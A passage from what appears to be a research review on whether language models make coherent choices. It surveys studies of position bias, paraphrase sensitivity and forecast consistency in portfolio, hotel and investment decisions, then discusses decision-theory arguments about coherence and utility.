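| Model | Identical portfolios | Transitivity | Irrelevant options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
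| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

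In the first test, "A" and "B" are the same portfolio, so the content gap is zero and only the premium remains. The score is twice the share of the less likely letter, so 0.836 means a 58% to 42% split and 0.088 means 96% to 4%. The choice doesn't affect the investment, but the test shows how strong the premium can be. A score of 0.088 implies a gap of about 3.1 logits, eight times Ministral 3's average premium on portfolios that differ.

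The transitivity score is the share of cases in which a model that ranks portfolio A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. Cycles were rare. The lowest score, 0.857 for Claude Haiku 4.5, may be partly due to chance. Buchanan and Foster estimated each of the model's preferences from 25 answers per prompt, and when two answers are almost equally probable, the one that appears more often in the sample may not be the more probable one.

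These scores probably overstate how coherent the models' choices would be in practice. Buchanan and Foster computed them from content gaps, after removing the premium, but a deployed model receives each pair in one order and chooses with the premium included. If the premium decides some of the close comparisons, the model's choices can form a cycle even if its content gaps contain no cycle.

For example, suppose a model scores portfolios X, Y and Z at 2, 1 and 0 on content and adds a premium of 1.5 to whichever is listed first. If the prompts list Y before X, Z before Y and X before Z, greedy decoding picks Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z. The choices form a cycle even though the content ranking is transitive, because the premium reverses the two comparisons with a gap of 1 and reinforces the third.

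The last column tests independence from irrelevant alternatives in Luce's sense. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others in return and risk, and compared the odds between the original two before and after. If $D$ is the change in the logarithm of the odds, the score is

$$\frac{2}{1 + e^{|D|}}$$

In a comparison, the odds would change 15-fold at Gemma 4's score of 0.122, but by only 17% at Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.920.

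A model can get a low score without changing its choice. If Gemma 4 favored one portfolio by 6 logits and adding a third option reduced that lead to 3.3, the model would get about this score, but greedy decoding would still pick the same portfolio. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not, and that this instability matters only when a model is nearly indifferent. Luce's condition is also stricter than coherence requires, since some sensible choosers violate it. The scores are best treated as evidence that the logit gap between two options depends on what else is in the prompt, so a model's choice can reverse when the gap is small.

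Buchanan and Foster suggest that the same sensitivity to position underlies both weaknesses, because models with a strong position bias tended to do badly on irrelevant options. The evidence for this is thin, since the correlation between scores on identical portfolios and scores on irrelevant options is only about 0.24 across the twelve models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, scored 0.000 on identical portfolios and 0.802 on irrelevant options, while Gemma 2 scored 0.797 and 0.327.

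### Three wordings of one question

Buchanan and Foster also compared their three wordings of the portfolio question on the seven open models. The main results come from the conversational version. The compact version gives a brief instruction and then only the figures for each portfolio, and the neutral version has full sentences but no words such as "options" and "choose".

Every model still preferred the dominating portfolio every time under all three wordings, but other results varied considerably. Ministral 3's score for identical portfolios rose from 0.088 with the conversational wording to 0.725 with the compact one, so the shorter prompt removed most of its position premium. Gemma 2's score fell from 0.797 with the conversational wording to 0.173 with the neutral one. Transitivity fell to 0.893 for Ministral 3 with the compact wording and to 0.890 for Gemma 2 with the neutral one.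 Gemma 4 did poorly on irrelevant options under all three wordings, scoring between 0.122 and 0.281.

The wording also changed how much the models disliked risk. The table shows $\beta$ multiplied by 1,000:

| Model | Conversational | Compact | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 11.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
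| Gemma 2 9B | 7.9 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 |

Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 8B were fairly stable. Llama 3.1 8B was one of the most risk-averse models with the conversational wording but almost indifferent to risk with the compact one.

Changes of this size can reverse a choice even after both orders have been averaged. For example, suppose a safer portfolio has a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation, and a riskier one has a 12% return and a 30% standard deviation. With the conversational wording, the equation fitted to Ministral 3 gives the safer portfolio a value of 3.58 and the riskier one 0.14. With the compact wording, the values are 4.46 and 7.46. The content gap changes sign, so position does not cause the reversal.

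This is a prediction for one pair. Buchanan and Foster reported estimates for each wording but didn't count how many individual choices changed between them. Because wording affects the choice through the content gap, we can't predict from the premium alone how often a model will reverse its choice when someone rephrases the question.

### When the model reasons first

All of these results come from answers of a single token. Buchanan and Foster also told four of the open models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The position premium grew in all four:

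| Model | Premium without reasoning | Premium with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.30 | -1.14 |

After reasoning, the models also responded more strongly to content, but not by enough to offset the larger premium. Divided by $\kappa$ as before, the premium rose from 4.5 to 14.4 points of $V$ for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.9 to 6.4 for Ministral 3. For Qwen 3 8B, it went from 1.0 toward the first option to 1.9 toward the second.

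By the time such a model picks a letter, its prompt includes an explanation that usually leads to one of the options. If the order of the portfolios influenced an early token, the explanation may favor whichever portfolio came first, and the final logits then depend on that explanation as well as the original question. Buchanan and Foster similarly suggest that the reasoning may rationalize the bias. They ran this test only on small models they had told to reason, so the result may not carry over to models trained to reason at length.

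## What tests with sampling switched off have found

Switching off sampling removes most of the chance variation in a model's answers, so these tests give the clearest evidence of reversals. Results vary widely between models. Some small models pick whichever hotel is listed first nearly every time, while several larger ones give the same opinion on about 90% of questions when the wording changes.

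Most researchers switch off sampling by setting the temperature to zero. On a shared server, rounding can still differ between runs, and many studies include no repeat runs to measure the effect. In tests by Xin and colleagues, the final answers to between 1% and 3% of mathematics problems changed when the server was busier. Those answers were long, so one-letter answers probably change less often. Server noise could therefore explain part of a reversal rate of a few percent on a commercial service, but it could not account for a rate of 50%.

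### Rewording opinion questions

*Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) tested five models on 200 opinion questions about technology, public policy, work and education. GPT-4o mini wrote the questions and five paraphrases of each. One of the researchers checked that the paraphrases kept the meaning, and about 7% needed small corrections. The models had to reply "Yes", "No" or "Neither".

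The main measure is the share of a question's paraphrases that received the model's most common answer to that question. It averaged about 91% for DeepSeek Reasoner and about 90% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B had lower averages.

DeepSeek Reasoner's average of 91% means that 9% of paraphrases received an answer different from the most common one for their question. The share of questions containing a reversal is between 15% and 45%, depending on how these dissenting answers were distributed. Each question had five paraphrases, so each dissenting answer lowers its score by 20 percentage points. The share is 45% if no question had more than one dissenting answer, and 15% if the dissenting answers were concentrated in as few questions as possible, with the five answers split two, two and one.

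Alhetelah and Ahmad also calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures how well a model's answers to the original questions agree with its answers to the paraphrases, after allowing for chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Claude scored 0.67, Gemini and DeepSeek each scored 0.64, and GPT-3.5 and Llama each scored 0.31.

The two low scores are hard to interpret, because kappa can be low even when most answers match if a model gives nearly the same answer to everything. For example, if a model answers "Yes" 90% of the time and "No" otherwise, two unrelated answers would match 82% of the time. Its kappa would then be only 0.33 even if its answers to originals and paraphrases matched 88% of the time. GPT-3.5 and Llama agreed on 93% of prompts, which could easily happen if both answered "Yes" to almost everything.

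Alhetelah and Ahmad set the temperature to zero but report no repeat runs, so they haven't shown that their setup was deterministic. Some of their paraphrases also changed the question slightly. One original question was whether higher education should be free for students, and a paraphrase of it was whether it would be fair to make university accessible without financial burden. Someone who favors generous grants could answer "No" to the first and "Yes" to the second. The 9% figure therefore probably overstates how often rewording alone changed the answer.

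### Stable answers in broken formats

Rewording an instruction can make a model's reply unusable even when the answer in it stays the same. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury asked eight open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to sort 4,000 news items into four categories. The models had to reply in JSON, a structured format that other software can read, and quote some words from the text as evidence. Maiti and Chowdhury worded the instructions in four ways but kept the requirements the same.

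| Model | Measure | Original wording | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Reply contains valid JSON | 95% | 15% | 28% | 96% |
| | Same category as with the original | | 83% | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Reply contains valid JSON | 99% | 31% | 98% | 31% |
| | Same category as with the original | | 94% | 95% | 95% |
| Mistral 7B | Reply contains valid JSON | 97% | 96% | 98% | 97% |
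| | Same category as with the original | | 92% | 93% | 91% |

In one case, Qwen correctly labeled a golf story as sports under both wordings, but with the first paraphrase it left out the square brackets around a list. A person could still read the answer, but a program expecting JSON would reject it. An agent that depended on that program would fail at this step, even though the label was the same.

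Maiti and Chowdhury used a temperature of 0.2, so a little sampling remained, but they also ran each prompt three times, a control that many temperature-zero studies lack. Qwen gave the same category in all three runs of the original prompt for 98% of items, and under two different wordings for 94% to 95%. Rewording therefore changed at least 2% to 4% of its categories beyond the changes due to sampling. For Llama, all three runs agreed on only 88% of items, so sampling could account for most of its disagreements under the second and third paraphrases.

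One of the eight models, Olmo 3 7B, kept the same category for only 20% to 35% of items. However, its three runs of the original prompt agreed on only 34% of items, and only 38% of its replies to that prompt contained valid JSON. It probably often failed to give a readable category, which is a different problem from switching between categories.

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, also found replies in the wrong format at temperature zero. They tested five small models from 2025 on five variants of each of 150 prompts, made by changing the vocabulary, changing the grammar or expanding the text. For prompts that called for only a label or a single choice, about 78% of the replies to the variants were not permitted answers, because the models tended to write conversational prose. The type of task predicted these failures better than the model did.

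A reply with no recognizable choice is neither a reversal nor a stable choice. If a program marks every reply it cannot match as wrong, it will make the model's decisions look less stable than they are.

### Swapping the order of hotels

The largest reversal rates come from changing the order of the options. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested 28 models from eight companies on booking rooms at 179 real New York hotels. Each prompt listed the hotels' prices, star ratings, review scores and other features, and the model replied with one letter. The test included 1,800 choices between two hotels and 1,800 between three. Every model used greedy decoding and saw each choice with the hotels listed in two different orders.

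Kireyev doesn't report how often each model reversed its choice when the hotels were swapped, but we can work out a minimum from how often it picked the hotel listed first. Llama 3.1 8B picked the first of two hotels 94.2% of the time in the original order and 92.4% of the time after the swap. These percentages add up to 186.6%, so in at least 86.6% of cases it must have picked the first-listed hotel both times, which means it reversed its choice.

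| Model | Picked first hotel, original order | Picked first hotel, swapped order | Minimum share of choices reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 98.2% | 97.3% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.2% | 92.4% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.3% | 90.9% | 85.2% |

All five models gave a valid letter every time, so the software did not misread their answers. Rounding differences could not produce rates this high. Whoever sets the order of the listings can determine almost everything these models book.

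Kireyev classed the other 23 models as responding to the hotels, because they picked the first-listed one between 15% and 85% of the time. Some of them must still reverse their choices often. If a model picks the first hotel in a share $r$ of all its choices, counting both orders, then it must reverse at least

$$|2r - 1|$$

of them, since a model that never reversed would pick the first hotel exactly half the time. Mistral Nemo 12B picked the first hotel 80.7% of the time, which implies reversals in at least 61% of choices. Alibaba's Qwen 3 models clustered near 20%, so they reversed in about 60% or more, in favor of the later hotel. The larger Gemma 3 models from Google, at 56% to 66%, reversed in at least 12% to 32%. (These minimums are approximate, because the published rates include the choices between three hotels.)

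However, a rate near 50% does not guarantee consistent choices. A model could pick the hotel listed first both times in half of the choices and the hotel listed second both times in the other half. Its overall rate would be exactly 50%, but it would have reversed every choice when the order changed.

Kireyev also ran the five models whose choices depended most on position at a temperature of 0.7. Four still picked the first hotel between 89% and 99% of the time, so greedy decoding did not create their preference for it. To pick it 99.3% of the time at this temperature, a model must give "A" a lead of about 3.5 logits, if the lead is the same in every choice.

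Qwen 3 0.6B was the exception, falling to 52.2%. The same calculation gives "A" an average lead of only about 0.06 logits, which greedy decoding had turned into a first-place rate of about 98%. The model therefore appears to choose almost entirely by position at temperature zero and almost at random at 0.7, although its logits haven't changed.

### How much position is worth

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, ran a similar test with three larger models. They wrote 240 choices between two rooms in a Hong Kong hotel. The rooms differed in price, view, floor, cancellation terms and other features. Each model made every choice twice at temperature zero, with the two rooms in reverse order the second time.

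Reusens and colleagues fitted a logit equation to each set of choices, with a weight for each feature and a constant for the option listed second. Comparing that constant with the weight on price shows roughly how large a price difference would cancel out the effect of position. The rooms cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night.

| Model | Value of position, original order | Value of position, swapped order |
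|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | HK$960 in favor of the first room | HK$660 in favor of the first room |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HK$100 in favor of the first room | HK$150 in favor of the first room |
| GPT-4o | HK$20 in favor of the second room (not statistically significant) | HK$130 in favor of the second room |

Gemini's constant is larger than Llama's, but its choices depend far more strongly on price, so position changes fewer of them. Buchanan and Foster found the same relationship between content gap and position premium with portfolios. Reusens and colleagues don't report how many of the 240 choices reversed. The share could be substantial for Llama, whose position effect is as large as the effect of a large price difference.

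Reusens and colleagues also tried four smaller models but left them out of the main results, partly because these models consistently favored the first room. One of them, Llama 3.2 3B, always chose it. In Kireyev's test, the same model picked the first hotel only 56% to 66% of the time. Both tests involved hotels and used temperature zero, but their prompts differed. Reusens and colleagues described the rooms in sentences and presented the options as two scenarios, while Kireyev listed the features one per line. A model's position bias measured with one prompt may therefore not carry over to another, even for the same kind of decision.

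### When only one option can work

An option's position can also override a constraint stated in the prompt. Unlike a preference between two hotels, a choice under such a constraint can have a right answer. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, wrote 960 investment prompts and gave them to 30 models. Each prompt offered $20,000 in six months or between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time.

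Qwen 3 4B chose the larger sum in 47% to 53% of these cases. Rios-Sialer and colleagues traced this error rate, which resembles that of guessing, to the order of the options. A model that always picks the same position will choose each option half the time if each comes first equally often. The size of the larger sum and the format of the labels made almost no difference. The paper's main text gives no temperature for this test, but random draws would not make the choices depend on the order of the options.

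Without a deadline, the same model kept its preference when the options swapped places. Perhaps it clearly favored either the sooner or the later option, but a deadline that required it to compare dates made the two nearly equal. A small preference for one position would then be enough to determine the choice. A company that tested the model only on prompts without deadlines would have found it stable.

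### Longer lists

With more options, position can have a larger effect. Kireyev tested some of the models on 300 choices among five hotels, where an even spread would put 20% of choices in each position. Llama 3.1 8B picked the first hotel 61% of the time and Mistral Nemo 12B 56% of the time. The other models in this test picked it 2% to 10% of the time, and the preferences they had shown in pairwise choices predicted 42% to 52% of their choices.

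In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested open models from four families on questions with one correct answer each, including general knowledge questions from the HotpotQA dataset and medical questions based on hospital records. The main tests listed up to 160 options per question, and an extended test listed up to 640. For part of the analysis, they read the probability that the model would write each option's number, which involved no sampling.

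Accuracy fell as the lists grew. This alone doesn't show incoherence, because a chooser with a fixed but mistaken ranking may rank one of the added options above the correct one. A better test keeps the options the same and moves only the correct one. Lin and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B. The model found the correct answer less often the later it came in the list, and the effect was larger in longer lists. Every question that the model got right in one order and wrong in another is a reversal.

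The models' picks also clustered near the start of the list, even when Lin and colleagues numbered the options in reverse, so the cause is position rather than low numbers. Longer prompts can't fully explain the errors either. Adding 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on HotpotQA questions by 1.5 percentage points, but lowered its accuracy on the medical questions by 8.5 points.

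As the list grew, the correct answer's logit lead over the strongest wrong answer shrank and sometimes became negative, mainly because the correct answer's own logit fell. This may explain why position gains influence, since the same advantage from position decides more choices when the gap due to content is smaller. Lin and colleagues found that combining answers from several shuffled orders raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points with 160 options, which is further evidence that the order caused many of the errors.

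### Changing the description

A more attractive description of the same hotel room can also change a model's choices. In the main experiment by Reusens and colleagues, the prompts mentioned that the hotel club included breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. Without this detail, the amount Llama 3.3 70B would in effect pay for club access fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864, and the average value for each of the three models fell by almost half.

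Reusens and colleagues then extended the description of the harbor view, adding famous people's boats and sunsets over the water. The implied value of the view nearly doubled for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than quadrupled for GPT-4o and Llama. They call this positive framing, but the changes are not strictly frames, since a guest might reasonably pay for breakfast and a view of the sunset. The results show that a seller can influence the model's choices with a few extra words, but not that the model contradicts itself.

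Changing the currency is a purer test because, as in Arrow's example of the shopper whose income and prices all double, the numbers change but the options don't. When Reusens and colleagues converted every price from Hong Kong dollars to US dollars, most of the implied values stayed similar. However, the value of club access implied by GPT-4o's choices rose considerably, and one set of Llama's choices implied a willingness to pay for a lower floor.

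Paraphrasing the prompts in three ways hardly changed Gemini's implied values, changed GPT-4o's more, and changed Llama's the most. For some features, Llama's values ranged from positive to negative, so the model appeared to avoid a feature under some wordings that it would pay for under others. These values come from fitting an equation to all 240 choices, so they show a change in the model's overall pattern but not how many individual choices reversed.

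Kireyev's results on format are more reassuring. Kireyev gave six models the hotels as JSON records, and again with the price at the top of each description. In both formats, better reviews made every model more likely to choose a hotel. Higher prices made a hotel less attractive in all but one case, where price had almost no effect. The ranking of the models, from those most influenced by price to those most influenced by quality, also stayed nearly the same.

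Neither study used the classic frames from psychology, such as describing the same outcome in terms of lives saved or lives lost. A model that handles a change of currency well might still choose differently under those frames.

### Probabilities for linked questions

Models also make decisions by stating probabilities, and these have to fit together. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1, and so must those of a full list of outcomes when exactly one will occur. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, measures how far a set of forecasts is from the nearest set that fits. If the forecasts for a claim and its negation are $p$ and $q$, this distance is

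$$\frac{|p + q - 1|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

In the study's worst case, two models gave 0.84 to a claim and 0.89 to its negation, a distance of about 0.52.

One of Kotawala's experiments suggests that switching off sampling can make a model less coherent. It compares Claude Haiku 4.5's forecasts at two temperatures, using 60 groups of questions for each of the first three relations below and 30 for the last.

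| Relation between the questions | Average distance at T = 0.7 | Average distance at T = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation | 0.025 | 0.096 |
| Two claims and "both are true" | 0.019 | 0.023 |
| Two claims and "at least one is true" | 0.040 | 0.074 |
| A full list of outcomes | 0.058 | 0.025 |

Kotawala's models gave their probabilities as numbers, so an output of 0.6 at temperature zero is still a forecast of 0.6. Greedy decoding could have caused the incoherence if each forecast had instead been the share of "Yes" answers over many runs, because it would have turned a 60% share into 100% and made the forecasts fit together much worse.

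The method suggests a different explanation. In the main procedure, Kotawala first adjusts each set of forecasts to make it fully consistent, then takes the forecast for each question from a randomly chosen set. In this experiment, the sets came from four runs of the same model. Suppose one run's adjusted forecasts are 0.60 for a claim and 0.40 for its negation, and another's are 0.75 and 0.25. Taking the claim from the first run and the negation from the second gives 0.60 and 0.25, which add up to 0.85 instead of 1.

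If all four runs had been identical, any mixture of them would have fitted together perfectly and the distance would have been zero. The figures at temperature zero therefore measure how much the runs differed. Kotawala notes that the runs could differ only through leftover variation in how the server processed its batches, but still attributes the result to the model answering each question in isolation. On a truly deterministic server, the distance would have been zero for every relation, however badly the model's original forecasts fitted together.

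The experiment shows how little a temperature of zero can guarantee. A distance of 0.096 means that the sum of the forecasts for a claim and its negation differed from 1 by about 0.14 on average. At a temperature of 0.7, each forecast was an average of eight answers, which smooths out random differences. At a temperature of zero, the eight answers in a run may have been nearly identical to each other but different from those in the next run, so averaging may have helped less.

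Kotawala has better evidence that a single model's forecasts are inconsistent with one another. Haiku 4.5 forecast claims and their negations, and each forecast was the average of 4 to 24 answers. Adjusting the forecasts to make them consistent also made them more accurate. This improvement did not shrink toward zero as the number of answers grew, as it would have if random variation were the only problem. Some of the inconsistency is therefore in the probabilities the model tends to state, and deterministic inference would repeat it on every run.

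### Newer and larger models

Stronger models are generally more consistent in these tests. Across 18 models, Kireyev found a correlation of 0.63 between a public index of capability and how closely a model's bookings followed the hotels' features. Larger models did not always do better. Two models with 8 billion parameters nearly always picked the first hotel, while some with 3 or 4 billion did not.

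Consistent models don't necessarily agree with each other. GPT-5.4's choices implied that one more point in a hotel's review score was worth $107, compared with $222 for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano. A company that moved its booking agent to a cheaper version could get different hotels even if both versions were perfectly stable.

The gap between small and large models is widest in the investment test by Rios-Sialer and colleagues. The Claude models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 chose the option that could meet the deadline 95% to 100% of the time, so the order of the options can have changed very few of their choices. But the smaller Claude models seem to have followed a simple rule that stopped working when the deadline was further away, so their perfect scores may not extend to other versions of the test.

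Even strong models show some position bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the most stable values in the Hong Kong hotel test, but its preference for the first room was statistically significant in both orders. This bias would matter only when two rooms were close in value.

Kotawala repeated one forecasting experiment with stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The average distance for full lists of outcomes fell from 0.118 to 0.072, but the share of cases with some mismatch rose from 94% to 98%. This test used sampling and combined forecasts from different models, so it mostly shows that stronger models' forecasts differ less from each other.

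### Reasoning before answering

It is less clear whether reasoning helps. DeepSeek Reasoner was the most consistent model in Alhetelah and Ahmad's opinion test, but only by about one percentage point over Gemini 2.0 Flash, which answered directly. Several reasoning models were among the best performers in the investment test, but they are also larger and better trained than the models that failed, so the test can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

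A cleaner comparison is to have the same model answer with and without reasoning. Kireyev did this and found that reasoning changed how the models weighed price against quality. The choices of Phi-4 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, implied that an extra point of review score was worth about $1,020 when it answered directly, but $147 when it reasoned first.

A difference of this size can change which hotel the model books. Suppose two hotels are otherwise alike, but one costs $50 more a night and has a review score 0.2 points higher. At $1,020 per point, the better reviews are worth about $204, so the model would book the more expensive hotel, but at $147 per point they are worth only about $29, and it would book the cheaper one.

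In all five models that completed this test, reasoning reduced the weight on quality relative to price. Rios-Sialer and colleagues, however, found that the effect of reasoning differed between models, making one with 4 billion parameters more impatient for money and one with 8 billion parameters more patient. Lin and colleagues found that reasoning improved accuracy on long lists but did little to reduce the bias toward early options. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio tests, the position premium grew in all four small models when they reasoned first.

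Researchers can't easily run these comparisons on the newest models. Reusens and colleagues left out the GPT-5 family because they found it didn't support a temperature of zero. Kireyev reports using that setting with GPT-5.4, so support may depend on the version or the amount of reasoning the user requests. GPT-6 Astra always reasons before it answers, so nobody outside OpenAI can compare its answers with and without reasoning.

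## Whether a reversal under rewording is a real inconsistency

A model that books one hotel under one wording and a different hotel under another may still be consistent. Its goal may depend on the wording, the rewording may have changed the options or implied something about the facts, or the model may have had no preference between the hotels. Most of these explanations are correct for some reversals, so a reversal rate alone doesn't measure incoherence.

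### A utility function for every prompt

One defense would clear every deterministic model at once. It assumes that a chooser is coherent if its choices maximize some utility function, a rule that gives each possible result a number. Every deterministic model maximizes one. Write $\pi(x)$ for the action that a model takes on prompt $x$, and define the utility of taking action $a$ on prompt $x$ as

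$$U(x, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A utility function can assign 1 to the action the model takes on each prompt and 0 to every other action. Under that function, the model always picks the action with the highest utility. This holds even when rewording reverses the model's choice, because the two wordings are separate prompts and the actions are scored separately for each.

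Shah's 2018 AI Alignment Forum post, *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, uses the same construction with the whole history of the world so far in place of the prompt. Shah was responding to the argument that very capable AI systems must be coherent, and that coherent systems pursue goals, perhaps dangerous ones. Shah answered that coherence in this sense can't imply goals, since even a robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function of this kind. The post wasn't meant to show that all behavior is sensible.

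The construction works, but the function it produces is empty. Take the hash program that adds up character codes and picks tea if the total is even. Its utility function begins like this:

| Prompt | Utility of tea | Utility of coffee |
|---|---|---|
| "Tea or coffee?" | 1 | 0 |
| "Tea or coffee" | 0 | 1 |
| "Tea or coffee, please?" | ? | ? |

Nobody can fill in the last row without working out what the program does. (The codes add up to 1,960, so it picks tea.) The function is a record of the program's answers, so it can't be used to predict the answer to a prompt that isn't in it yet.

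A single ranking of the options predicts much more than separate utilities for each prompt. Suppose a test covers five hotels, which form ten pairs. With two orders and three wordings for each pair, there are 60 prompts. If the model follows a ranking and ignores the presentation, four answers can be enough to predict the other 56, provided they compare each hotel with the next one down. Any of those 56 answers could then prove the ranking wrong. If each prompt has its own utilities, the first four answers don't constrain the other 56. There are $2^{56}$ possible sets of remaining answers, about 72 quadrillion, and some choice of utilities fits each of them.

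The standard theorem on expected utility doesn't support the defense. Shah explains that most of its axioms concern choices between lotteries. If every action leads to a known result, those axioms don't constrain the agent's choices, and only transitivity is left. An observer can satisfy transitivity just by ranking the history the agent brought about above the alternative.

To tell useful utility functions from empty ones, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, proposes that a system is goal-directed if treating it as a maximizer is the most efficient way to predict it. We could predict the twitching robot with a program that prints "twitch" over and over. A program that models the whole world and picks whatever maximizes the robot's peculiar utility function would be longer and no more accurate.

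The same comparison works for hotel bookings. In Kireyev's test, Mistral 7B picked the first of two hotels more than 99% of the time, so a program that always picks the first hotel predicts nearly all of its bookings. Adding prices and review scores would make the program longer and could hardly improve its predictions. In Buchanan and Foster's study, predicting the portfolio choices well requires the returns and risks in addition to a bonus for position, so it makes sense to say that those models have preferences about investments as well as a position bias.

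Shah objected that this definition is too broad for arguments about AI risk, because many people can best predict what their laptop will do by imagining that it wants something, yet those laptops pose no risk of taking over the world. The objection seems right, but it matters less here, where the question is only whether a preference helps to predict choices.

Grace (2021) replies differently in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, arguing that behavior can look coherent from outside when the system producing it is not. In one example, an assistant program buys a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week and can't attend the classes. An observer could think the program wanted this exact sequence of purchases. But if it has separate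 tendencies to favor gym access, better memberships and saving money, and weighs them differently at each step, it has wasted a dollar a week by its own standards.

Researchers can sometimes check which of these descriptions is right by reading the logits of models with published weights. In the example with returns of 5% and 12%, Ministral 3 favored the riskier portfolio based on content, but the order of the portfolios had a larger effect, favoring whichever came first. A preference for first-listed portfolios would explain the letters the model picks, but the logits also show its preference for the riskier portfolio, which works against the order effect when that portfolio is listed second.

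Grace also acknowledges that coherence arguments may not apply to something that has no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in a certain way. Llama 3.2 1B, which always picked the first hotel, may be an example. It would be odd to call its preferences about hotels inconsistent when there is no evidence that it has any.

### Two descriptions or two options

A more modest defense is that the two prompts offered different options. If "the safer portfolio, listed first" and "the safer portfolio, listed second" count as different options, a model can choose one and reject the other without contradiction.

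Redescribing the options is often the right response to an apparent inconsistency. Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether a choice function is consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. His best-known case is a polite dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the fruit basket but would take an apple if there were two, because she sees taking the last apple as a different act from taking one of two.

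In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou (2018) retells another of Sen's fruit examples, in which the choices form a cycle. A guest chooses between two desserts, and the host eats the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. But when the choice is between the two apples, she politely takes the small one.

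Without some limit, though, anyone with circular preferences could remove the cycle by splitting one option into two, and transitivity would no longer rule anything out. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) gives the example of Herb, an investor whose only aim is a high return. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He can break the cycle by counting "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as two options, ranking the first at the top and the second at the bottom.

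In 1991, the philosopher John Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His alternative lets people split outcomes as finely as they like but requires them to be indifferent between versions that don't differ in that way. Under either rule, moving a portfolio down the list can't make it rational to drop that portfolio.

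Some of the changes in the model tests pass Broome's test and some don't:

| Change between the prompts | Could it justify a different choice? |
|---|---|
| Two hotels swap places in the list | No, because the guest gets the same room at the same price |
| Prices appear in US dollars instead of Hong Kong dollars | No, if the conversion is right |
| The description of the hotel club adds breakfast and evening cocktails | Yes, because a guest may want them |
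| "Free" university becomes university "without financial burden" | Yes, because generous grants could provide the second without the first |

The defense succeeds in the last two rows. The model faced a different decision problem there, so its change of answer isn't a reversal.

The main difficulty with Broome's rule is deciding which differences count. In Broome's example, Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but he would choose mountaineering over staying home because refusing it would be cowardly. Cowardice seems a fair reason to treat staying home instead of mountaineering as a different outcome from staying home instead of visiting Rome. In Filipović's version, which draws on an objection by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing that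 after turning down real mountains. If feeling silly counts, it is hard to see why Herb's dislike of particular match-ups shouldn't.

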